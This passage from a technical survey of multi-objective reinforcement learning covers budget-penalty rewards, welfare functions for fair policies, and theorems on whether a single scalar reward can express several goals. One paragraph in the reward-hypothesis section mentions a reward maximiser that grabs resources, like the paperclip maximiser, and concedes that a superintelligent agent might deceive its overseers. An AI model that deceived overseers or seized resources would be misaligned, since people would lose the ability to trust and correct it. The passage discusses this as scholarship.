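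Ten of the eleven rewards depended on the budget, and the other depended only on whether the agent solved the task. The six in the table all give 1 for solving the task within budget and 0 for failing within budget. They differ in what they give an agent that exceeds the budget, which the table shows for an overrun of 50%. The last two columns compare the rate of success within budget. They show how often each reward had the highest rate at an individual budget, and how many percentage points it fell below the best reward on average.

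| Reward | Solved, 50% over | Failed, 50% over | Came top | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid penalty after the limit | 0.54 | −0.46 | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | 16.1% | 6.00 |
| No reward if over budget | 0 | 0 | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Learned price plus penalty for size | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 10.8% | 2.92 |
| Learned price only | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 3.1% | 7.46 |
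| Penalty for size only | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3.1% | 14.01 |

If $R$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is spending divided by the budget, the sigmoid reward is

$$R + 1 - 2\sigma\big(2\max(0,\, c-1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The penalty is zero up to the limit and approaches 1 as overspending grows, so a narrow miss costs little.

The fixed penalty generally led to the best compliance, which is how often the agent finished within budget when nothing forced it to stop. Under this reward, any failure within budget scores higher than a success just over it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent became hesitant near the limit, which would explain why it solved fewer tasks than the agent that received no reward for overspending.

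The learned penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, with a separate one for each budget size so that an agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones. The target was for at most 5% of runs to exceed their budget. For the larger model, each update raised the penalty by 0.06 times the excess over that target. For example, if 45% of runs exceeded their budget, the penalty rose by 0.024. Lamb and colleagues capped the penalty so that solving a task over budget never scored lower than failing it within budget, so training may not reach the 5% target.

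The learned penalty did poorly on its own. One reason, according to Lamb and colleagues, is that training compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and if all eight exceed the budget, they receive the same penalty, which cancels out. A penalty that grows with the overrun still separates small overruns from large ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because giving zero reward to attempts that exceed the budget has the same weakness and did well. One difference is that the learned penalty starts at zero, so at first the agent earns full reward for solving tasks over budget.

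Overruns were comparatively small both with a fixed penalty and with no reward for overspending, even though a fixed penalty takes no account of how far the agent overspends. Letting agents overspend during training also helped. The average gap was 3.33 points when runs that crossed the limit could finish but earned no reward, compared with 7.56 when every run was stopped at the limit.

Even when told they had 36 steps, the untrained models solved only 37% (larger) and 19% (smaller) of AppWorld tasks within budget. Three of the budget-trained agents learned to make about 1.9 app calls per step when they had only ten steps, while the agent trained on success alone made about one. The better rewards also helped at budget sizes the agents hadn't trained on and in a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

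The ranking of the leading rewards is uncertain because most results come from one training run each. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training in one setting, success at medium budgets varied between runs by about ten points with the size-only penalty and by a few points with the sigmoid. The sigmoid generally stayed ahead of the size-only penalty at tight and medium budgets, but the 0.4-point gap between the top two averages means little. No reward produced perfect compliance, so a user with a strict limit still needs software that stops the agent at the limit.

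## Fair combinations of objectives

When each objective is the welfare of a different person or group, the total can be high even if someone gets almost nothing. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) imagine a delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the weights on those places, the agent neglects others instead.

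Suppose the courier robot serves two villages and can follow one of three policies, which bring them an average of (9, 1), (5, 4) or (4, 4) deliveries a day. Maximizing the sum selects (9, 1), because it totals 10 deliveries and the others total 9 and 8. The fairer alternatives are *welfare functions*, which are utility functions applied to people's returns.

### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

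Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, ask that a fair combination of objectives have three properties. *Efficiency* rules out dominated policies, so (5, 4) must rank above (4, 4). *Impartiality* means that it doesn't matter who gets which return, so (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. *Equity* means that an outcome improves when a better-off person gives part of their advantage to a worse-off one, as when (9, 1) becomes (6, 4). Economists call this a Pigou-Dalton transfer.

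Treating groups impartially can mean treating the people in them unequally. If the first village has 900 residents and the second has 100, (9, 1) gives every resident the same share.

The split (5, 4) is more even than (9, 1) but has one delivery fewer. Choosing between them requires a welfare function that specifies how much of the total to give up for equality.

### Four criteria

*Max-min* scores a policy by its worst-off person. *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the returns, and the *generalised Gini function* is a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to whoever has the least:

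$$\text{Nash}(\mathbf{v}) = (v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n)^{1/n} \qquad \text{Gini}(\mathbf{v}) = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \cdots + w_n v_{(n)}$$

Here $v_{(1)}$ is the lowest return, $v_{(2)}$ is the next lowest, and so on. The weights are positive and decreasing, and they sum to 1. For the villages, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

*Lorenz dominance* compares policies by running totals instead of a single score. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) sort a policy's returns from lowest to highest, and the running totals form its *Lorenz vector*. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

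| Returns | Sum | Max-min | Nash | Gini | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.67 | (1, 10) |
| (5, 4) | 9 | 4 | 4.47 | 4.33 | (4, 9) |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | (4, 8) |

Max-min ranks (5, 4) and (4, 4) equally, so it can select the inefficient (4, 4) unless the designer breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off village. Nash and Gini both select (5, 4), although Gini would select (9, 1) if the weight on the worse-off village were below 4/7.

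Lorenz dominance eliminates only (4, 4). The Gini function is a positively weighted sum of the Lorenz vector's entries, so a Lorenz-dominated policy scores lower than the policy that dominates it under every choice of Gini weights. A designer who wants a fair split but hasn't chosen the weights therefore needs to consider only the undominated policies.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) places three of these functions in one family, the *generalised p-means*:

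$$M_p(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

This is the ordinary average at $p = 1$, approaches Nash welfare as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches max-min as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. For the villages, (5, 4) scores higher than (9, 1) once $p$ drops below about 0.74. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same family with $\alpha = 1 - p$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the worst-off.

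### Changing the units or the zero point

All this assumes that the villages' rewards are comparable. The table shows which policy wins if someone changes how one village's reward is measured.

| Criterion | Original | First village × 2 | Second village × 10 | Second village + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (5, 4) | (9, 1) |
| Max-min | (5, 4) or (4, 4) | (5, 4) or (4, 4) | (9, 1) | (9, 1) |
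| Nash | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (9, 1) |
| Gini | (5, 4) | (9, 1) | (5, 4) | (9, 1) |
| Lorenz | (9, 1) and (5, 4) | (9, 1) and (5, 4) | (9, 1) and (5, 4) | (9, 1) |

Only Nash welfare is unaffected by every change of units, because rescaling one person's reward multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. Fan and colleagues tested this with an agent that collects gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare collected about the same mix as before.

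Moving one village's zero point changes the result under every criterion except the sum. Adding ten units to the second village's returns makes it look well off, so the fair choice is to help the first village. That is right only if the ten units are real deliveries from another service rather than the result of an accounting convention. If both zero points move by the same amount, max-min and Gini still rank the policies as before, but the Nash ranking may change. For example, adding 20 to every return gives (29, 21) and (25, 24), and the first policy now has the higher product.

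Nash welfare is also zero whenever anyone gets nothing, however well the others do, and it can't be used with negative returns. Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each return before taking logarithms, which slightly shifts the zero point.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for Nash welfare from four axioms. Three are efficiency, impartiality and continuity. The fourth allows a comparison between two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under them. They prove that when every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and functions that rank policies identically satisfy all four axioms. Max-min and Gini fail the ratio axiom.

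This argument relies mainly on the ratio axiom, and ratios mean little without a meaningful zero. In Nash's original theory of bargaining, zero is what each party has without a deal. A designer who can't identify such a point has no strong reason to accept the axiom. Mandal and Gan offer partial reassurance to anyone worried about the worst-off. They prove that the best policy for Nash welfare gives each person at least $1/n$ of what the max-min policy would give them, or half for two villages.

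### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

If the designer applies Nash welfare to average returns (SER) and knows how the environment works, computing the best randomised policy is easy. Fan and colleagues instead maximise the average welfare of single episodes (ESR). They prove that even approximating this maximum is intractable, including in problems with no randomness that are small enough to store in a table.

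The proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among several people who value them differently, into a reinforcement learning problem. Each item becomes a state, and each action gives the item to one person, who receives its value as a reward. The agent then moves to the next item. A policy is therefore a way of dividing the items, and its Nash welfare equals that of the division.

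With a plain sum, the agent can consider each item separately and give it to whoever values it most, but under Nash welfare an item's best recipient depends on who gets the others. Dividing 20 items among five people requires only 20 states and five actions, but there are about 95 trillion possible divisions. Earlier work had shown that for some constant factor above 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a division within that factor of the best unless P = NP. The same limit must apply to finding policies. This worst-case result lets the number of people grow, so it does not rule out methods such as Peng, Tian and Fain's planner, whose running time is exponential in the number of objectives.

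Fan and colleagues' method, *Welfare Q-learning*, lacks the guarantee. For each state and action, it stores a vector of estimated future returns, one per person. To choose an action, the agent adds each action's vector to the rewards it has already collected and picks the action whose sum has the highest welfare. To update an estimate, it finds the action in the next state whose vector has the highest welfare, ignoring rewards already collected, then moves the estimate towards the latest reward plus that discounted vector.

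An agent that forgets past rewards can lose more welfare as the number of people grows. In one example, one of $n$ people, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the agent then gives one unit to everyone except a person of its choice. The agent achieves a Nash welfare of 1 if it remembers who received the first unit, but averages $1/n$ if it doesn't.

The stored estimates still leave out past rewards, so the agent can underrate a plan that starts unevenly and evens out later. The courier's busy morning caused the same problem under Chebyshev scalarisation. The proof that the estimates converge also has a gap, because it assumes that a small change in the table causes only a small change in the next update. But (9, 1) and (1, 9) have equal Nash welfare, so a change of 0.01 can determine which of them the update uses, and each entry then changes by about 8.

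The method nevertheless worked well in two simulated tasks. In the first, a taxi had to serve several routes, and the method achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. No agent trained to maximize a weighted sum served every route. An agent that switched routes every 227 steps did almost as well as the method, but the researchers had to search for that interval. In the second task, resources appeared and vanished at random, and the switching agent did worse because it passed by resources it wasn't currently collecting.

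### Finding a max-min policy by adjusting weights

Max-min over average returns is more tractable. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the lowest return is also the lowest weighted average of the returns, over all possible weights. If policies may be random, this gives

$$\max_\pi \min_k V_k^\pi \;=\; \min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_\pi\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi.$$

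The right-hand side is the best achievable weighted score, minimized over the weights. For any fixed weights, finding the best score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

In White's one-state example, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a weight of $w$ on the first objective, the best weighted return is the largest of $30w$, $30(1-w)$ and 10. Its minimum is 15, at $w = 0.5$. But the first two actions tie at that weight, and an agent that always takes one of them earns nothing on the other objective. Park and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, which makes the agent take each of these two actions with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)})$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this probability is 0.498, and the average discounted return is 14.98 on each objective.

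Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights and train a Q-network on the weighted reward plus the entropy bonus.
2. Make about 20 copies of the network. Change the weights slightly at random for each copy, and update it once using the same stored experience.
3. Estimate each copy's score from the starting states and use linear regression to find how the score varies with each weight.
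4. Discard the copies and move the weights in the direction that lowers the score, keeping them non-negative with a sum of 1.
5. Train the main network with the new weights and return to step 2.

The score is most sensitive to the weight of whoever has the highest return, so changing the weights to lower the score shifts weight towards the worst-off. For two people, restricting each weight to between 1/3 and 2/3 would give the Gini function from the village example instead of max-min.

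Park and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights at a crossroads where most cars came from the north and south. Each direction's return was negative and proportional to its waiting time. With their method, the worst direction scored −1,455, compared with −2,397 for an agent trained on the average of the four directions. The algorithm ended with 73% of the weight on north and south. A third agent scored −1,837, but it was trained to maximise the average of each episode's minimum, which is not the measure used in this comparison.

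In a version of Four-Room with one item of the first type and three of the second, the method collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average, while the agent trained on average rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56. One policy can collect every item in this version, so the objectives don't really conflict, and the result is evidence of better learning rather than a fairer compromise.

### Transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

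Michailidis and colleagues used Lorenz dominance to plan a new public transport line. They divided Xi'an in China into 841 grid cells and Amsterdam into 1,645, and the agent extended the line for 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. They sorted the cells by house price into two to ten groups. Each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line met. Lorenz dominance depends on units, so counting trips instead of shares could change which lines look fair.

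Two networks, PCN and LCN, take a desired return as input and learn by imitating recorded episodes. PCN, the existing method, favours episodes near the Pareto front, while the newer LCN favours those near the set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. In an experiment with ten groups in Xi'an, PCN produced more than 60 policies and LCN fewer than ten.

LCN scored higher than PCN for any number of groups on *Sen welfare*, which multiplies the total return by one minus a measure of inequality. This is expected, because LCN looks for equal outcomes. LCN also had the larger hypervolume with more than four groups, even though hypervolume does not reward fairness. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the Pareto front becoming too large for PCN to learn well. A third method, GPI-LS, did worst, but they trained it for only 30,000 steps, compared with more than 200,000 in its original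 tests on large problems.

Planners can relax the fairness requirement by comparing policies on $\lambda$ times their sorted returns plus $1-\lambda$ times their Lorenz vectors, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. For example, a policy worth (4, 4) eliminates one worth (6, 1) only when $\lambda$ is at most 1/3. In one example with three groups, a line planned with $\lambda = 0$ scored 52, 61 and 47, in units of 0.0001, and one planned with $\lambda = 1$ scored 33, 63 and 50. The first line has both the higher total and the more even split, so fairness did not reduce the total in this example.

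Lorenz dominance still keeps some lopsided policies. Michailidis and colleagues note that it keeps (8, 0) alongside (3, 4), because (8, 0) has the higher total. To steer training away from such policies, they also tried ranking recorded episodes by their distance from a balanced target.

### Sets of fair policies

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one network to produce policies for many settings of the Gini weights. Because the Gini function sorts the returns, these weights control how strongly to favour whoever is worse off, not which person to favour. One version of the network takes only the current state as input, a second also takes accumulated rewards, and a third adds random choice of actions.

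They state that a convex coverage set always contains a best policy for the Gini function. This is true if the set includes random mixtures, but not if policies must be deterministic. If we treat the two objectives in the original courier example as people, C has a Gini score of 4 and A and B each score 3.33. But the coverage set contains only A and B. Siddique, Li and Cao acknowledge that their method may miss concave regions of the front.

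They tested it on three simulated problems: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. Their methods had the highest Gini scores on all three, although the competing methods weren't trained for that measure. The table compares hypervolume for the random version and the best competitor, with the reported spread across five runs.

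| Problem | Random fair version | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Otters and abalone (× 10⁴) | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 2.82 ± 0.03 |
| Resources (× 10⁵) | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Advertising (× 10⁹) | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Only the resource problem shows a clear gain in hypervolume. On the other two, the results suggest only that aiming for fairness didn't reduce hypervolume.

### Fair on average and unfair every time

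Fan and colleagues object to judging fairness by average returns. In their example, which resembles the courier's coin toss between A and B, every episode leaves one of the two people with nothing. Judged by average returns, this policy still beats one that always gives both people slightly less than they average under the first.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, reply that only the welfare of average returns (SER) can guarantee fair treatment, because welfare functions are nonlinear. This claim is hard to accept as stated, because when the welfare function is concave, SER is never below the average welfare of returns (ESR), which is Fan and colleagues' standard. A policy that scores well on ESR therefore scores at least as well on SER.

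A better reply is that some episodes are unavoidably unfair. Suppose the courier has one parcel a day, which either village could use. Each day one village gets nothing, so the daily Nash welfare averages 0 whether the robot takes turns or always serves the same village. Judging by each village's average instead favours taking turns, which is enough unless someone on the route, such as the pharmacy, needs supplies every day. Economists also disagree about fairness under uncertainty, and Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from assumptions about choices under uncertainty.

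The reply also fits poorly with the method Siddique, Li and colleagues propose, which leaves a trained policy unchanged but adjusts the probabilities of its actions using the rewards each person has received so far. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had already proved that fairness of long-run averages or discounted returns doesn't require this memory, because some randomized policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. In episodes of fixed length, the agent would also need to know the time. Memory of past rewards is most useful when each episode has to be fair, which is Fan and colleagues' goal. A designer who wants both kinds of fairness could use Kim and colleagues' combined formula.

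## Whether one scalar reward can express several goals

Designers would not need most of the methods described so far if they could write a fair division, a spending limit and a strict priority as one ordinary reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that they can. The *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits this hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how much the reward has to express and what information it may use.

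### Reward is enough, and the reply

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different claim, about where intelligence comes from. They propose that abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise when an agent maximises reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Their main AI example is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings while learning Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

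This claim could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false, because it needs only some single reward that leads to intelligence, not one for every goal. But Silver and colleagues also make a claim about what rewards can express when they write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also point out that a single reward is a vector with one entry, which makes scalar learning a special case of multi-objective learning, while Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as the special case. This supports Vamplew and colleagues' argument only if some vector problems have no scalar equivalent, which is what the two groups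 disagree about.

Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their evidence from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company, and their brains value food more when they are hungry. But a single reward function can also give a hungry animal more for food if hunger is part of the state, which weakens this evidence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal rewards, as animals did, but think building them in is more practical.

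Vamplew and colleagues' claims about safety need separate support. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They prefer a system that computes policies for many utility functions, so that people can choose one, review what happens and change the trade-off. If the system's estimate of which trade-off people would want is too uncertain, it would hand the decision back to them or shut down safely.

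These are good reasons to keep the rewards separate, but they would hold even if a single reward could express the same goal. A danger nobody thinks of will still be missing from the reward vector, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum of pebbles and safety is still a maximiser. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers. They expect separate rewards to make such an agent more transparent, but not necessarily manageable.

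### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent goes through, and between gambles over histories. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state and action, or on the agent's latest observation and action. Such a reward can express a person's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

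- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, even if the coin is biased.
- *Continuity*: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
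- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The fifth makes it possible to build up this utility one step at a time:

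$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the rest of the history and $r(t)$ is the reward. Bowling and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Several of the courier owner's possible criteria break at least one axiom.

| Criterion | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Smaller of the two averages (SER) | independence |
| Average of each day's smaller total (ESR) | temporal γ-indifference |
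| Most energy saved, with at least three deliveries on average | independence and continuity |
| Strict priority on average deliveries, then energy | continuity |

An owner who judges each option by the smaller of its two average rewards prefers C, worth (4, 4), to A, worth (10, 0). Mixing each with B, worth (0, 10), by a fair coin toss reverses the preference, because A and B average (5, 5) while C and B average (2, 7).

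Under ESR, a scalar reward can fail because the value of the next reward can depend on the rewards already received. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good on their own, but (0, 4) is better by 4 if the first reward was (4, 0), and no discount factor γ can turn a difference of 0 into 4.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that limits on averages break two of the axioms. The same happens with the courier. An owner who needs three deliveries a day on average prefers C to D, because C saves more energy, and D to B, because B makes no deliveries. If the robot runs C with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it meets the limit when $p$ is at least 0.75, and it then saves at least four units, which is better than D's three. When $p$ is below 0.75, the gamble misses the limit and is worse than D, so no value of $p$ makes it exactly as good as D.

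*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markovian reward therefore accepts all five axioms. They can no longer call two outcomes incomparable, or hold that no amount of one good makes up for another. The committee that could not weigh a faster train line against a fine view would have to set an exchange rate between the two.

### Harsanyi's theorem

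In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to derive a weighted sum. He considered a group of people and someone who has to form preferences on the group's behalf. His theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four axioms, so a utility function $U_i$ describes them.
2. The preferences formed for the group also satisfy the axioms, with a utility function $U_G$.
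3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that, for some constant $c$ and weights $w_i$,

$$U_G = c + w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \cdots + w_nU_n.$$

The weights can be negative unless the group is also required to prefer any option that all its members prefer. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) adds that the theorem assumes all members agree on the probabilities.

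We can test the theorem on the courier by treating deliveries and energy as two people, each of whom cares only about their own average. Suppose a new policy gives (5, 5) every day. Both people are indifferent between this policy and a coin toss between A and B, so the third condition requires the group to be indifferent too. An owner who wants balance every day breaks that condition, preferring the new policy because the coin toss leaves one objective with nothing. An owner who wants balance on average is indifferent but breaks independence, as the example with C and B showed.

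Neither owner seems irrational. The usual argument for independence is that only one branch of a gamble happens, so the other should not affect the choice. This is convincing for a single gamble, but over a year of daily coin tosses, the robot runs A on about half the days and B on the rest, so deliveries on some days make up for the lack of them on others. If the owner treats the whole year as one outcome and judges it by the smaller total, the preference satisfies independence again. The problem is then an ESR problem with a year-long episode, and the preference violates Pareto indifference instead.

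Pitis uses the theorem to interpret the nonlinear welfare functions that some designers use for fairness. If the individual values and the group's value are all von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, any function applied to the individual values before adding them up must be linear. So if a designer uses a nonlinear function, at least one of these values is not a utility in this sense.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

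Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. They consider any criterion that ranks policies by their average returns on several objectives. They then ask whether a single Markovian reward can rank every policy in the same order, including random policies, with the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor. If some reward can, then so can a weighted sum of the original rewards:

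$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + w_2R_2(s,a) + \cdots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

The proof starts from how often a policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If $m_\pi(s,a)$ is this count, the average return under any reward $R$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,m_\pi(s,a).$$

The average returns on all the objectives are therefore linear functions of the same counts. If a new reward ranks policies only by those averages, its own average return cannot change when the counts change but the averages stay the same. Because that return is also linear in the counts, it has to be a weighted sum of the objectives' average returns.

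Harsanyi's theorem does not give this result directly, because it covers finitely many outcomes and every possible gamble over them. A reinforcement learning problem can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the possible gambles.

Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, no single Markovian reward can express a lexicographic order, max-min, a count of satisfied targets or a constraint. For example, a single reward can express max-min if the same objective is always the lowest, and it can express a constraint if every policy meets the constraint.

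This result depends on including random policies. Suppose the courier picks a policy each morning and receives a reward of 4 for C, 3 for D and 0 for A or B. This reward ranks the four policies by the smaller of their two averages, even though it is not a weighted sum of deliveries and energy. But a coin toss between A and B also earns 0, while the owner who judges by averages values it at 5, more than C.

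The same reward is exactly right for the owner who judges each day separately. The theorem does not cover that owner's criterion, ESR, because ESR depends on more than the average returns. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate, about transforming the return from one reward, comes closer. When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, a second Markovian reward can put all conceivable histories in the same order as the first only if its return is a positive multiple of the first return plus a constant.

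This rules out the standard ways to model caution. A cautious user might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, and could express this by maximising the average logarithm of the return. No Markovian reward has a return equal to that logarithm for every possible history. A designer can sometimes construct such a reward for a single environment, for instance if no two histories lead to the same state. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

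### Ranking every policy or choosing one

Skalse and Abate's main theorem depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. A single reward is enough if the designer only wants one particular policy to be best, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by giving +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This reward makes C the best policy, which no weighted sum of deliveries and energy can do.

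Skalse and Abate prove the same point and call the question trivial when posed this way. They prefer to compare rankings because training on a hard problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better suboptimal policies from worse ones. The recipe does this badly. A robot that copies nearly all of C's moves but never hands over a parcel would score higher than one that makes the same deliveries as C by another route. The designer also has to know C in advance, which leaves little to learn.

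The requirement that a reward rank every policy correctly may be too strict. Training produces only some of the possible policies, so a reward could work well even if it misranks many absurd ones. Skalse and Abate leave open how much utility a designer might lose by approximating a multi-objective criterion with a single reward.

A designer can also ask for something in between, such as a set of acceptable policies that are all optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always go in the same direction, no matter which. If a Markovian reward makes always going north and always going east both optimal, it also makes it optimal to go north in some states and east in others. That mixed policy breaks the requirement, so no Markovian reward expresses the task. For the same reason, a reward that makes the courier's coin toss optimal must also make A and B optimal.

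Abel and colleagues likewise find tasks that no Markovian reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also describes efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

### Work, play and different discount factors

So far, every objective has had the same discount factor. Pitis shows that a weighted sum can fail when the discount factors differ, even if the user accepts linear weights. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play matters little. Working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted returns.

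| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Playing today adds 0.5, and delaying the work subtracts 0.3. Seen from today, playing again tomorrow would add only 0.25 and subtract 0.27. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, with play worth 0.5 again, so it postpones work again. It does this every day and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

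Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires both the individual objectives' preferences and the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and *dynamic consistency*, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's action match the preferences held tomorrow. He also requires that the combined preferences satisfy Pareto indifference, that the combining rule work for any set of individual preferences, and that every objective have some influence. If there are at least three policies, none a mixture of the other two, no combined preference based on the current state alone can meet all these requirements.

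The proof takes policies that one objective ranks equally and the other doesn't. Only the second objective then affects the choice, so the combined preference must use its discount factor. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also use the first one's. With nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, this gives

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma,$$

where $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the combined discount factor. Both equations can hold only if all three discount factors are equal.

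The solution is to let the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides by the combined one:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

If both weights start at 1 and $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$, then on the second day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing that day would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and subtract 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned.

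The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective. Remembering every choice would take far more memory, since even 20 steps of work or play allow about a million histories. In this example the discount factors are constant, so the weights depend only on elapsed time, and tracking that would be enough. Pitis leaves the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ open and calls it a question of values.

A consistent agent may also be undesirable, because it follows its first-day preferences on every later day. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades. He tests it in a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play more over the first ten steps. With a fading factor of 0.95, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps. Under the first-day preferences, this behavior has a value of 3.163, compared with 3.200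 for following the original plan forever.

Most multi-objective problems avoid this difficulty because the standard MOMDP uses one discount factor for all objectives. Pitis acknowledges that a designer could impose a common discount factor. But if the objectives belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot, doing so overrides what at least one of them wants.

### Adding the past to the state

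Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a good reply to many of these results, that the state leaves out something the agent needs. Including the rewards collected so far in the state turns an ESR problem into an ordinary one. Bowling and colleagues show that a similar approach works for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, if the reward at each step is the change in utility and can depend on the whole history.

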